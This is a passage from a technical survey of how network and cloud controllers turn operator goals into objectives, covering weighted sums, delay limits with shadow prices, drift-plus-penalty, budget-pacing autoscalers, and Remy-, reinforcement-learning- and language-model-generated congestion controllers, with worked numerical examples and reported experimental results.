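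The experimental results were better than the worst case. The experiments covered four design problems on seven real network layouts of 11 to 114 nodes, again with simulated architects. Net10Q needed five questions or fewer to match what a simpler program achieved in ten. That program also showed only designs that were optimal for some objective, but it did not use the answers to narrow the search. An earlier method, which compared pairs without looking for informative ones, had barely improved after 100 questions and reached about 60% of the best achievable score. Most of these tests favour Net10Q because the hidden objectives fitted its templates, and a real person's may not.

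The more interesting evidence, though thin, comes from a pilot study with 17 people, most of them network researchers or practitioners. Each chose a policy for dividing bandwidth among four classes of traffic and answered up to ten questions, typically taking 8 to 12 seconds over each. All 14 who were later asked said the final design was consistent or somewhat consistent with their policy. Nobody tuned weights by hand for comparison, so the study cannot show how much better the questions work than hand tuning. Sixteen of the 17 wanted to keep low-priority traffic from starving, and 14 wanted to favour high-priority traffic, but they disagreed considerably about how far to go, so no default weights would have suited them all. The participants were also architects, and their answers stand in for those of the people who use the network.

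### Outcomes that no weights select

Some good outcomes stay out of reach however patiently an operator tunes a weighted sum. Suppose a service can run in three configurations, and the controller minimises cost + w × delay:

| Configuration | Cost | Delay | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 10.5 | 11 | 12 |

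A, B and C are all on the Pareto frontier, since none has both lower resource use and less delay than another. B beats A only if the delay weight w is above 1.25, and beats C only if w is below 0.8, so no weight selects B. As an operator gradually raises w, the delay stays at 10 until w reaches 1, then drops to 1. But minimising resource use with a delay limit of 6 does select B.

Running A half the time and C the other half gives an average cost of 5.5 and an average delay of 5.5, both lower than B's. A weighted sum scores that mixture halfway between A and C, so B can never beat both. Liao, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Operable Pareto Front* that, in general, linear weights cannot select any outcome that lies inside the region spanned by mixtures of the others. The single-server queue has no such outcomes, because its curve is convex and every point on it is optimal for some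 w. Weights miss some outcomes when the choices are discrete, such as the number of servers.

Whether the operator should choose B depends on whether the delay limit applies to the average or to every request. If only the average matters and switching adds no delay or resource use, running A five-ninths of the time and C the rest gives an average delay of 6 with a resource use of 5, which is less than B's. If every request must finish within 6, that schedule breaks the limit whenever A is running, and B is the right choice.

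Changing the formula can make B look better or worse. Multiplying cost by delay, as in the energy-delay product, increases B's disadvantage, with a score of 36 against 10 for each of the others. Adding the squares of cost and delay selects B, with a score of 72 against 101, because squaring penalises one very large value more than two moderate ones.

### Controllers that take the weights as an input

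A learned controller usually has its weights fixed before training, so an operator who changes her mind has to train a new one. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Congestion Control*, avoid this by giving the weights to the controller as an input, next to its measurements of the network. Their system, MOCC, takes three positive weights that add up to 1 and computes the reward

w₁ × throughput/capacity + w₂ × lowest delay/current delay + w₃ × (1 − share of packets lost).

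The neural network takes as input the same weights that the reward uses. The weights change during training, so the policy learns to avoid high delay when w₂ is large and tolerate it when w₂ is small. Training on every combination is impossible, so Ma and colleagues use 36. They start with three widely separated combinations, then move step by step between neighbouring ones, assuming that similar weights have similar best policies. Training took 5.2 hours with 36 combinations and 28.2 hours with 171, and the results were comparable.

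When an application arrives with new weights, MOCC can use its existing policy at once and then refine it. Refinement took 288 seconds, 14.2 times faster than Aurora, an earlier learned controller with fixed weights. Each refinement step also trains on a set of past weights so that the policy keeps performing well for old applications. MOCC's reward for the old application fell by less than 5%, while Aurora's fell from 916 to 156. Across 100 sets of weights and ten simulated networks, MOCC also scored better than a collection of ten Aurora models trained for different weights.

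Gains over CUBIC, a widely used hand-written scheme, varied among real applications. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, video streaming averaged 4.4 megabits per second, against 3.3 for CUBIC. For a video call with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the average delay between packets was 3.0 milliseconds, against 7.9 for CUBIC. A large file transfer improved by less than 2%. That test used weights of 1, 0 and 0, although Ma and colleagues had excluded zero weights from training because the resulting policies were too aggressive to suit any application.

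MOCC makes the weights easy to change, but specifying them is still hard. Although all three terms lie between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.5 on delay is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the travel time. For the single-server queue on the 10-megabit line from earlier, with no lost packets and the video-call weights, the best utilisation is 90% when the round trip to the server takes 120 milliseconds of travel time, and 73% when it takes 12. Below 0.3 milliseconds, the controller scores highest by sending nothing. With no travel time, the delay term equals one minus the utilisation, so the controller should fill the line if throughput has the larger weight and leave it empty if delay does. Ma and colleagues concede that choosing the best weights still takes human expertise, and suggest that a program might one day learn them from an application's goals.

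A request for an outcome is easier to check than a request for a weight. Liao and colleagues built a controller of this kind, PrefDT, for two simulated drones that carry computers and process tasks for people on the ground. Every second, PrefDT decides where each drone flies, which users the drone serves and how much of each task it takes over. Flying and computing use energy, and users wait while their tasks run. A rescue team might want short delays while it searches for survivors and long flights afterwards.

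PrefDT is a Decision Transformer, a neural network of the type used for language models that learns to continue a recorded sequence of targets, situations and actions. To produce its training data, the researchers searched over simple flight rules with ten adjustable numbers, flew the best rules 50,000 times in simulation, and labelled each flight with the balance of delay and energy it achieved. The network learned to imitate the flight that matched the label. In use, it receives one target for delay and one for energy, and after every second the program subtracts what the drones have used, so the energy number is the budget still left.

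A new setting took 0.41 seconds of computation on one processor core, against 252 to 341 seconds for solving the problem from scratch and 988 seconds for training a new policy. The outcomes were in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between request and result, and they spanned almost the whole range that the original rules could reach. The rank correlation needs a separate check because a controller can produce an excellent range of trade-offs without following requests. One variant of PrefDT, for example, had the best frontier in its group of tests but a rank correlation of only 0.64.

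Tracking actual energy use helped when conditions changed. Liao and colleagues raised the energy needed for flight by half in mid-flight, and PrefDT finished on average 0.6% over its budget, while a fixed flight rule finished 17% over. But the budget is a target for PrefDT rather than a limit, so many flights exceed it even when the average is close, and 70% did. In the runs where the researchers requested only 90% of the true budget, the share of violations fell from 30.5% to 23.8%, so a safety margin helped only a little. This is a serious weakness for a drone that must land before its battery is empty.

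### Limits and their shadow prices

The operator can instead set a maximum acceptable delay, and the controller then optimizes resource use within that limit. In the single-server queue with capacity 1, a delay limit of T ≤ 10 allows a load of up to 0.9.

The operator has named no weight, but her limit implies one. Raising the limit from 10 to 11 would allow a load of 0.909 instead of 0.9. For small changes around T = 10, the load rises by 1/T² = 0.01 per unit of extra delay. This rate is the shadow price of the limit, written p, and it measures how fast the optimum improves as the limit is loosened. A controller that maximises x − 0.01T chooses the same operating point, so setting the limit at 10 is equivalent to giving delay a weight of 0.01.

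When conditions change, a fixed limit keeps the delay constant, while a fixed weight lets it vary. Suppose burstier traffic makes every delay four times as long at the same load. With the weight fixed at 0.01, the controller lets the delay rise to 20 and lowers the load to 0.8. With the limit fixed at 10, it has to lower the load to 0.6, and the shadow price of delay rises to 0.04.

A controller can find the price by trial. It maximises x − pT for its current p, measures the delay, and then applies

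p ← max(0, p + η(T − 10)),

where η is a small step size. Too much delay raises the price, and too little lowers it. This is a Lagrangian update, after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, whose method turns a limit into a priced term. Starting from p = 0.0025 in the original queue, the delay is 20. With η = 0.0005, the next three prices are 0.0075, 0.0083 and 0.0088, and the delay falls to 11.5, then 11.0, then 10.7. Close to the solution, each update removes about a quarter of the remaining error. A step above 0.004 would make the price overshoot by more each time.

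In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on x − pT while p is still changing, and the trained policy suits only one limit. Liao and colleagues trained a separate policy of this kind for each of three energy budgets, using two million simulated steps each time. These policies were more accurate than PrefDT at those budgets (relative error 0.107 versus 0.178), but any other budget would have needed another training run.

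The price also has the same limitation as linear weights. With configurations A, B and C and a limit of 6 on the delay, the update raises p while A is running and lowers it while C is running, so p hovers around 1. The service never runs B but alternates between A, with a delay of 10, and C, with a delay of 1, so the delay is 6 only on average.

### Letting the queue set the price

The drift-plus-penalty method, which the electrical engineer Michael Neely developed for communication networks, applies a similar idea to work that can wait. Take a computing service whose electricity costs 1 or 5 per job, changing at random from hour to hour. Let Q be the number of jobs waiting. Each hour the controller chooses b, the number of jobs to run, to minimise

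V × price × b − Q × b,

where V is a number that the operator sets. The rule that follows is simple: run at full capacity if Q is greater than V × price, and otherwise run nothing. With V = 10, the service works in cheap hours once more than 10 jobs are waiting, and in expensive hours only when more than 50 are. With V = 100, those thresholds become 100 and 500.

The name describes how the expression is derived. The drift is the expected change over an hour in Q²/2, which measures the backlog. If a jobs arrive and b finish, the drift is at most Q(a − b) plus a constant B, which depends on how many jobs can arrive or finish in an hour. The penalty is V times the electricity cost, and the controller minimises the sum of this penalty and the bound on the drift. It cannot influence a or B, so this is the same as minimising the expression above.

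If prices and arrivals vary independently from hour to hour and the service has some spare capacity, the long-run average cost is within B/V of the lowest possible, and the average backlog stays below a bound that grows in proportion to V. The controller needs no forecast and no information about how often electricity is cheap. Multiplying V by ten cuts the guaranteed excess cost to a tenth but lets the average backlog, and by Little's law the average wait, grow about tenfold.

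Q/V behaves like the learned price p with a step size of 1/V. It rises when more jobs arrive than finish, and the service works when Q/V exceeds the price of electricity. The same method can also enforce a limit on average delay. The controller keeps a running total that rises when delay is above the limit and falls when it is below, and treats that total as another queue. But V still weights cost against waiting, so it is no easier to choose than w.

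### Spending a budget of violations

Cloud services usually state their limits as service-level objectives (SLOs), for example that 95% of a month's requests must finish within 500 milliseconds. Liu, Farkiani and colleagues (2026), in *BACC*, treat the 5% that may be slow as a budget to use by the end of the month. Their autoscaler, also called BACC, adjusts the number of running copies of a service (replicas) to the load. Its stated objective is to minimise the average number of replicas while keeping slow requests within the budget over the month.

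Every five minutes, BACC forecasts peak demand for the next few minutes and corrects the forecast using recent errors. The size of the correction depends on a risk tolerance, the accepted chance that demand will exceed the corrected forecast. For example, if BACC has 99 past ratios of actual to predicted demand and the tolerance is 5%, it uses the 95th smallest ratio. If that ratio is 1.3, BACC provides for roughly 30% more demand than forecast. At a tolerance of 50%, it uses the middle ratio, which adds no margin if the forecasts were right on average. BACC then divides the corrected demand by the load one replica can carry within the SLO to get the number of replicas needed.

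The risk tolerance a follows the record of violations:

a ← a − η(v − ε),

where ε is the budget, such as 0.05, and v is the violation rate so far or over the latest 24 hours, whichever is higher. The step η is 1 when violations are over budget and 0.2 when they are under, so BACC becomes cautious faster than it relaxes. At a violation rate of 8%, the tolerance falls by 3 percentage points every five minutes, and at 3% it rises by 0.4. A further rule lowers it when the remaining budget could not absorb the expected violations. Late in one 24-hour test, a burst of requests arrived when little budget was left, and this rule cut the tolerance from 31.7% to 12.8%.

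Liu and colleagues simulated five recorded workloads from Microsoft's Azure cloud, with limits on either request delay or processor use and compliance targets of 95% and 99%. BACC met all 20 combinations. The standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud services, met 16, and BACC used 10.7% to 55.5% fewer replicas in those 16. When the researchers held the risk tolerance fixed, the service met every target but left 42% to 100% of the budget unused. Adjusting the tolerance reduced the number of replicas by up to 35%.

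The comparison with the Kubernetes autoscaler probably overstates what BACC would save an operator who tunes the autoscaler for each service. The researchers chose one autoscaler setting per type of limit and target, and required it to work for all five workloads during the two days they used for tuning. The setting needed for the burstiest workload therefore gave the other four more capacity than they needed. The comparison with a fixed risk tolerance does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that pacing the budget saves resources.

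Tests on a real Kubernetes system matched the simulations in which autoscaler met the limit. On the burstiest workload, violations averaged 4.3% with BACC and 9.7% with the standard autoscaler, but BACC needed about 50% more replicas to achieve this. BACC does not guarantee compliance, and Liu and colleagues say that some workloads could still exceed the limit.

### The judgement inside a limit

Choosing a limit on delay, such as "at most 50 milliseconds", still requires weighing delay against resource use, although people who dislike weights often say it doesn't. Limits do have practical advantages. Everyone understands milliseconds, an operator can check the limit without solving anything, and a customer can put it in a contract.

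The cost model for renting capacity, in which a unit of capacity costs c and a second of one request's waiting costs h, can be used to calculate the value that a delay limit implicitly places on waiting time. For a service with 100 requests per second, a mean delay of 50 milliseconds takes 20 units of spare capacity, which is the cheapest choice if h/c is 4. A service with 10,000 requests per second needs the same 20 spare units for that delay, but they are the cheapest choice only if h/c is 0.04. An operator who holds both services to 50 milliseconds is therefore valuing a second of a customer's time at the larger service at a hundredth of its value at the smaller one. She may have a good reason, such as a delay below which nobody notices an improvement, but if she chose 50 because it is a round number, she created this hundredfold difference unintentionally.

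A limit also provides no incentive to improve results that already meet it. On the steadier of the two workloads in the Kubernetes tests, both autoscalers met the 5% limit, but 1.94% of requests were slow or failed with the standard one and 3.80% with BACC. At about 12.4 million requests a day, that is some 230,000 more slow or failed requests daily. In return, BACC ran 1.3 fewer replicas, each with a quarter of a processor core, which saved about eight core-hours a day. This is an improvement by the stated objective, but few operators would knowingly accept that trade, even for a small test service. The 5% limit was probably meant as the worst acceptable result, but optimising for fewer replicas moved normal performance closer to it.

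The count also doesn't measure how severe a violation is. A request that takes 501 milliseconds uses as much of the budget as one that fails altogether, so a controller gains nothing by completing requests that are already late.

A limit can also be impossible to meet. In the queue with capacity 1, the delay cannot fall below one service time, so no load satisfies a limit of half a service time. A Lagrangian update would then keep raising the delay multiplier indefinitely, and the controller would end up sending nothing. When the energy budget is below what the drones need to stay in the air, PrefDT instead keeps running at its minimum energy use and exceeds the budget. Either response could be right, depending on the system, but the limit alone does not determine which.

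An operator can avoid the worst of this by putting a price on breaking the limit, much as the architect's formula charged extra for latency above 28. Let the controller maximise

x − k × max(T − 10, 0).

In the original queue, any k above the shadow price of 0.01 keeps the delay at 10, so the operator doesn't need an exact value. With the burstier traffic, the strict limit's shadow price rises to 0.04. If k = 0.02, the controller then lets the delay rise to about 14 and keeps the load at 0.72, whereas the strict limit would have cut the load to 0.6. The operator still has to choose k, but she can do so by answering an easier question about the most throughput she would give up to reduce a delay above the limit by one unit.

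## Computing a controller from a stated objective

A formula for throughput and delay ranks outcomes, but a computer on a network needs rules for when to send each packet. Remy, a program that Winstein and Balakrishnan presented in 2013, finds such rules by search. It takes the designer's assumptions about the network and the designer's goal as separate inputs, so when a controller does badly, designers can often tell which of the two was wrong.

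### The three inputs

Remy takes as input a model of the network, a model of the traffic and an objective. The network model covers a range of networks, because the kind of network a sender will face on the Internet isn't known in advance. For their general-purpose controllers, Winstein and Balakrishnan specified a single shared link with a speed of 10 to 20 megabits per second, a round-trip travel time of 100 to 200 milliseconds, up to 16 senders, and a buffer that never overflows. In the traffic model, each sender alternates between sending and pausing for random periods that average five seconds.

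Each connection's score is again U_α(x) − δ·U_β(T), with throughput x measured only while the connection has data to send, and Remy adds up the scores. Winstein and Balakrishnan tried two special cases, the logarithmic form

log(throughput) − δ log(delay),

and −1/throughput (α = 2 and δ = 0), which leaves delay out altogether.

The researchers had not yet worked out how to serve people with different objectives on one network. They acknowledge that the formula does not represent users' "true" preferences, so a high score is better evidence that the search worked than that users are better off.

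### The search

The best possible controller would base every decision on the full history of what the sender had sent and received. Finding it is computationally hopeless, so Remy's controllers keep only three running numbers:

- the average time between recent acknowledgements, the receipts that the receiver sends back
- the average time between the moments when the sender sent the packets they acknowledge
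- the latest round-trip time divided by the shortest so far

A sender can detect a queue from the intervals between outgoing packets and between returning acknowledgements, and from the ratio of the current round-trip time to the round-trip time without queueing. If packets leave every 2 milliseconds and acknowledgements return every 3, the queue is growing. If the round trip takes 150 milliseconds without queueing, a ratio of 1.2 means that packets are waiting about 30 milliseconds.

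Winstein and Balakrishnan left packet loss, the signal most versions of TCP rely on, out of the controller's inputs. A controller whose objective penalises delay should rarely fill a buffer, and one that ignores losses won't slow down when a wireless link loses a packet by chance. They also left out the round-trip time itself, so that the controller would not learn different behaviour for long and short paths.

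The controller is a table of rules. Each rule covers a range of values for each of the three signals and prescribes one action with three parts. A multiplier m and an increment b change the congestion window, the number of packets that may be in transit without an acknowledgement, from W to mW + b. The third part, r, is the minimum time between packets. For example, a rule with m = 0.9, b = 2 and r = 1.5 milliseconds shrinks a window of 60 packets to 56 and lets the sender release at most one packet every 1.5 milliseconds. The sender looks up the matching rule each time an acknowledgement arrives.

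Remy starts with a single rule for all situations: m = 1, b = 1 and r = 0.01. The window then grows by one packet per acknowledgement, so it doubles every round trip and soon swamps the link. Remy improves on this as follows:

1. It draws at least 16 networks from the model and simulates 100 seconds on each, with every sender using the current table. The total of the senders' scores is the table's score.
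2. It takes the rule that the senders used most and tries roughly 100 changes to its action, some small and some large. Every trial uses the same networks and the same random numbers, which reduces the part that luck plays in the comparison. Remy adopts the best change and tries again from there until no change helps.
3. It moves on to the next most-used rule, until it has improved all the rules in use.
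4. After four such rounds, it splits the most-used rule at the median value of each signal. Two halves in each of three dimensions make eight new rules, which start with the same action and can then develop separately.

The finished table divides common situations into many small boxes and rare ones into a few large boxes. Each general-purpose table took three to five days of processor time to compute, or a few hours on machines with many cores, and had between 162 and 204 rules. The table stays fixed once senders use it.

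Remy may not find the best possible table, because it changes one rule at a time and accepts only changes that raise the score immediately. Winstein and Balakrishnan tried to write better controllers themselves and failed. They also could not explain clearly why the generated controllers work, beyond observing that these controllers seem to optimise their objective well.

### Eight senders on one link

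The first test used conditions inside the design ranges, with eight senders sharing a 15-megabit-per-second link and a round-trip travel time of 150 milliseconds. The senders transferred files averaging 100 kilobytes, with pauses averaging half a second between them. Winstein and Balakrishnan ran the test in ns-2, an independent simulator, to check that the controllers had not merely adapted to quirks of Remy's own simulator.

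Three controllers, designed with δ = 0.1, 1 and 10, made up the whole Pareto frontier of the test. As δ rose, queueing delay and throughput both fell. The controller designed with δ = 0.1 had higher median throughput than any hand-written scheme and a shorter queue.

The values of δ have to be this far apart because the formula uses total delay, most of which is travel time. Halving a queueing delay of 16 milliseconds shortens the total from 166 milliseconds to 158, or about 5%. For that reduction, the controller should give up at most 0.5% of its throughput if δ is 0.1, 5% if it is 1, and 39% if it is 10.

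The next table shows the gains of the δ = 0.1 controller on this link and on a simulated mobile connection. A throughput figure of 2 means twice the rival's median throughput, and a delay figure of 2 means half the rival's median queueing delay. A figure below 1 means the rival did better.

| Rival | Throughput, 15 Mbps link | Delay, 15 Mbps link | Throughput, Verizon | Delay, Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
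| CUBIC | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Compound | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Vegas | 3.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| CUBIC with sfqCoDel | 1.4 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Compound was then the default in Windows. Vegas slows down when round-trip times rise, without waiting for losses. The last row adds sfqCoDel, router software that gives connections separate queues and drops packets when delays persist.

The largest number in the table, 7.8, is partly due to the choice of workload. The sfqCoDel software starts dropping packets only after the queueing delay has stayed above 5 milliseconds for 100 milliseconds, and 100-kilobyte transfers often finish before that happens. Winstein and Balakrishnan say that sfqCoDel did shorten CUBIC's delays in other experiments with longer transfers. This objection applies less to the gains over CUBIC and Compound, though they too come from a simulation of a network that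 Remy had been designed for.

For the mobile test, Winstein and Balakrishnan recorded the download capacity of Verizon's LTE network while on the move and replayed it in the simulator with four senders. The speed varied between 0 and 50 megabits per second and the travel time was 50 milliseconds, both outside the design ranges. The controller still did better than CUBIC and Compound on both measures, but its queueing delay was about 2.3 times that of Vegas.

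The controller still beat Vegas comfortably on the objective it was designed to optimize. With δ = 0.1, about 9% more throughput makes up for a delay 2.3 times as long, and the controller had 120% more throughput. Someone on a phone call might well have preferred Vegas, and would have needed a controller with a larger δ.

### An objective without delay

Winstein and Balakrishnan also simulated a datacentre, where 64 connections shared a link of 10 gigabits per second and each sent 20 megabytes at a time on average. With an empty queue, a round trip took 4 milliseconds. Here they gave Remy the objective −1/throughput, which favours short transfer times. They compared the resulting controller with DCTCP, a hand-written scheme for datacentres.

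| | Mean throughput | Median throughput | Mean round trip | Median round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remy's controller | 175 Mbps | 158 Mbps | 34 ms | 39 ms |
| DCTCP | 179 Mbps | 144 Mbps | 7.5 ms | 6.4 ms |

The throughputs are close. Remy's controller has the lower mean and the higher median, which fits its objective, because under −1/x a slow transfer lowers the objective more than an equally large gain elsewhere raises it. But the mean round-trip time with Remy's controller is four and a half times as long.

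Winstein and Balakrishnan attribute the delay to the type of queue. DCTCP ran with active queue management, which marked packets once the queue passed a threshold. Remy's controller ran with a plain router that dropped packets when its 1,000-packet buffer was full.

The router must have made some difference, but it is unlikely to have been the whole cause. On the 15-megabit link, where the objective included delay, Remy's controllers kept their queues short with the same plain type of router and the same 1,000-packet buffer. In the datacentre, a table that halved the round-trip time without changing throughput would have scored no better, so the search would not have favoured it. Running Remy again with a positive δ on the datacentre link would have helped to separate the effect of the router from that of the objective.

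The size of the gap is puzzling under either explanation. At 10 gigabits per second, 1,000 packets of the usual 1,500 bytes drain in 1.2 milliseconds, so a full buffer could not by itself add 30 milliseconds to a round trip. The loss rate was also higher, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment is a clear example of an objective that permits long delays, but the 34-millisecond figure is a poor guide to their length in a real datacentre.

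Whether −1/throughput was the wrong objective depends on what else uses the link. If the datacentre only copies large files, a longer round trip does little harm as long as the transfers finish on time. But users would notice the delay if their short requests had to wait in the same queue.

### A wrong model of the network

Winstein and Balakrishnan point out that two computer-generated controllers can differ for only three reasons: different assumptions about the network, different goals, or a more effective search for one of the controllers. To study the assumptions alone, they designed two controllers with the same objective, log(throughput) − log(delay), for a path with two senders and 150 milliseconds of travel time. One controller assumed a link speed of exactly 15 megabits per second, and the other assumed a speed between 4.7 and 47 megabits per second.

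The specialised controller scored best at 15 megabits per second, but its score fell quickly at higher and lower speeds. The broader one beat CUBIC with sfqCoDel over almost all of its tenfold range of speeds and did worse outside it. A different value of δ would not have fixed these drops, because both controllers were doing badly by the designers' own formula.

If a controller scores well in simulation but badly on the real network, the network model is probably at fault. Widening the design ranges can help in that case, but not if the objective is at fault.

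In *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control* (2014), Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues asked which errors in the network model matter most. As a benchmark, they calculated the score of a hypothetical "omniscient" controller that knows the whole network and when every sender starts and stops, and gives each sender its fair share with no queue. In a simple test with two senders, Remy's controller came within 5% of the omniscient controller's throughput and within 10% of its delay.

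Link speed mattered less than the 2013 test suggests, provided the design range was wide. Sivaraman and colleagues designed four controllers for ranges centred on 32 megabits per second, the narrowest spanning a factor of two and the widest a factor of 1,000. Between 22 and 44 megabits per second, where the narrow-range controller should do best, the widest-range controller came within 3% of its throughput but had 46% more queueing delay. Each controller outperformed both CUBIC and CUBIC with sfqCoDel over its whole design range.

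They describe this as weak evidence of a trade-off between breadth and performance, but that description depends on the objective. If the narrow controller's queue adds 10 milliseconds to 150 of travel time, a queue 46% longer raises the total delay by only 3%, so the formula's value barely changes. A designer who cared only about queueing delay would consider the broad controller substantially worse.

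To test the effect of the number of senders, Sivaraman and colleagues designed five controllers for a 15-megabit link, one for 1 or 2 senders and the others for up to 10, 20, 50 and 100. The controller for up to 100 senders came close to the omniscient score over most of the range, but lost throughput when only a few senders were active. The controller for 1 or 2 senders failed badly with 100. If the buffer never dropped packets, the queue became very long, and if the buffer was finite, senders lost so many packets that they sent more repeats than new data.

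How much a sender should speed up when another stops depends on how many share the link. If one of two senders stops, the other should double its rate to use the free capacity, but if one of 100 stops, each of the others should speed up by only 1%. If they all doubled their rates, the link would receive almost twice what it can carry. A sender sees only its own packets and acknowledgements, so it has to guess how many others there are, and its guess depends on the range of conditions it was designed for.

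Errors in other parts of the model did less damage. A controller designed for a travel time of exactly 150 milliseconds worked well from 50 to 250 milliseconds but very badly below 50. Varying the travel time between 145 and 155 during the design was enough to give good results from 1 to 300. On a path with two congested links, a controller designed for one link averaged 17% less throughput than a controller designed for both, but still about seven times as much as CUBIC. When design time is limited, modeling the number of senders well is therefore more important than modeling the exact layout of the network.

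All of these results come from simulators. *Pantheon* (Yan, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a public test system that runs congestion-control schemes, including one of the 2014 Remy controllers, over real Internet paths. In more than a year of measurements, no scheme did well everywhere, and many did not behave as their creators intended. One scheme, PCC, had the lowest delay on a mobile connection in California, but on a path from Brazil to Colombia its delay was 20 times that of the lowest-delay scheme.

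The same project gives some support to simple network models. Yan and colleagues found that a simulated path with a few adjustable properties, such as link speed, buffer size and loss rate, could reproduce the throughput and delay of many schemes to within 17% on average, once they had tuned those properties to each real path. Designers may find it harder to know which values a controller will meet than to make the simulation detailed enough.

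### Comparing network signals under many objectives

Because Remy accepts any objective, researchers can also use it to find out which conclusions hold regardless of the weight on delay. Datacentre routers can now write measurements, such as queue length or link utilisation, into passing packets. Packet space is scarce and the measuring circuits are part of the hardware, so manufacturers have to choose which measurements to offer. *No Signal to Rule Them All* (McClure, Dukkipati and colleagues, 2026) examined which of these measurements help congestion control most.

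McClure and colleagues computed a new controller for each combination of signals and objective and compared the scores, rather than adding a measurement to one existing controller, which might use it badly. They used five weightings of log throughput against log delay, equivalent to δ = 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2 and 100. They built the controllers for research and do not propose to deploy them.

R+, a newer version of Remy, tests each table on 200 sampled networks because results became consistent only with more than 50. Winstein and Balakrishnan had thought that their original controllers were probably not overfitted, since they could always simulate more networks. But in the datacentre conditions studied for R+, the original procedure did overfit, producing controllers that did especially well on the few sampled networks at the expense of others.

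R+ also changes how a rule controls the sending rate. In the original Remy, a rule sets a fixed minimum time between packets, even if its box covers both slow and fast senders, which need different values. In R+, the sending rate depends on how fast the sender's packets are currently getting through. With this change and the larger sample, R+ scored at least as well as the original Remy on every test network, and over 50% better on more than a tenth of them.

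Router measurements added little on average. The best scores with them were within 3% of the scores of controllers that used only what the sender can observe, and controllers using different router measurements scored within 1% of one another. Controllers using the best router measurement beat those that relied on packet loss alone by 30%.

These are percentages of a logarithmic score, in which each doubling of throughput adds 1. With equal weights, R+ scores about 3.4, so a 3% difference is about 0.1, equivalent to 7% more throughput at the same delay. That gain is modest, but an operator of a large datacentre might pay for it.

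The averages also hide a difference between controllers that measure link utilisation and those that measure the queue. Utilisation doesn't show how overloaded a full link is, so controllers that rely on it keep the link slightly below capacity, which usually means short delays and some lost throughput. Queue length doesn't show how far a link is below capacity, so controllers that rely on it maintain a small queue to keep the link busy. This usually gives higher throughput and longer delays.

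With 16 to 64 senders, keeping traffic just below capacity no longer works for someone who wants short delays, because so many senders start and stop. Controllers that used link utilisation had longer delays than those that used queue length. Compared with controllers that had no router measurement, those that used link utilisation scored significantly worse in 39% of the networks, while those that used queue length scored significantly better in 59% and significantly worse in none.

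McClure and colleagues tested the main finding on BBR, a widely deployed hand-written scheme. Adding rules based on router measurements cut its delay sharply with almost no change in throughput. Similar rules based on round-trip times, which any sender can measure, did nearly as well, so the benefit came mostly from the rules rather than the router data.

In 2014, Sivaraman and colleagues gave their controllers four signals and found that removing any one of them lowered performance. By contrast, when McClure and colleagues removed the round-trip ratio, the sending rate and the receiving rate in turn, the average score barely changed. The two studies used different networks and searches. McClure's controllers without the round-trip ratio caught up only after the team rescaled the remaining signals and trained for eight rounds instead of five. A signal can therefore look indispensable because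 the search makes poor use of the others.

The study covers only averages, and all the senders in a simulation shared one objective. Within those limits, it supports the conclusion that, in most conditions, the choice between these measurements matters less than having a controller designed to use them. A manufacturer can use this conclusion without knowing each customer's δ.

### Letting a language model write the formula

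*Utility Function is All You Need* (Rozen-Schiff, Schiff and Schmid, 2026) automates a step that Remy leaves to people. Its system, GenCC, builds on a type of controller that adjusts its rate by trial instead of using a table of rules. Each sender tries a rate for a short interval, computes a score from the rate, the losses and the changes in round-trip time, and moves its rate in the direction that raises the score. Researchers normally write that scoring formula by hand. GenCC has a language model, GPT-5, write it as a short piece of code, then runs the resulting controller on a test network.

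GenCC needs a second objective to decide which formula is best. Each connection in the tests requires a minimum rate, and the researchers divide its actual rate by that minimum. The lowest of these ratios, averaged over ten 30-second runs, determines the formula's score. In the most successful variants, the model either tried to improve the best formula so far, given its score, or worked from a description of the mathematical properties the formula should have.

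Five connections with very different requirements shared each link. The best generated formulas improved on Hercules, a recent hand-designed scheme for such mixtures, by 142% on a simulated home broadband line, 67% on a satellite link and 37% on a mobile one. The model usually found its best formula within ten attempts. Choosing the highest of many noisy results exaggerates these gains somewhat, but the formulas from the two best variants also averaged nearly 90% of the optimum when Rozen-Schiff and colleagues tried them on the other kinds of link.

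The language model can put any penalty for delay into the formula it writes, and the senders will respond to it. But the ratio GenCC uses to choose between formulas contains only sending rates. GenCC can therefore choose a formula that fills the buffer if it raises the rate of the worst-served connection, even when that connection is a control channel that needs quick responses but little capacity.

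## Reward functions in reinforcement-learning controllers

Remy compares controllers by their scores over whole simulated runs, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every step. The designer therefore has to decide how to score a fraction of a second of network traffic or 15 seconds of a cloud service's operation.

### Aurora

Aurora is a small neural network that adjusts a computer's sending rate at regular intervals. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained it with the reward

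10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss,

where throughput is in packets per second, latency is in seconds, and loss is the share of packets that the receiver never acknowledged. One more packet per second adds 10 points, one more millisecond subtracts 1, and one more percentage point of loss subtracts 20. Aurora should therefore give up a tenth of a packet per second to save a millisecond, and two packets per second to avoid a percentage point of loss.

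Apart from the loss term, this reward is the weighted sum x − wT with a very small weight on delay. In the single-server queue, it is highest when the mean delay is 100 milliseconds, whatever the speed of the line. The 10-megabit example line would then run at 98.8% of capacity, and the delay on a call would be eight times as long as at 90%.

Jay and colleagues scaled the reward coefficients to balance throughput against latency on their training links, which carried 1.2 to 6 megabits per second. On the slowest link, each waiting packet of 1,500 bytes adds 10 milliseconds of delay, so a queue of 100 packets cancels the entire throughput reward. On a link of 128 megabits per second, a queue of 1,000 packets reduces the reward by 94 points, less than a thousandth of the throughput reward for a fully used link.

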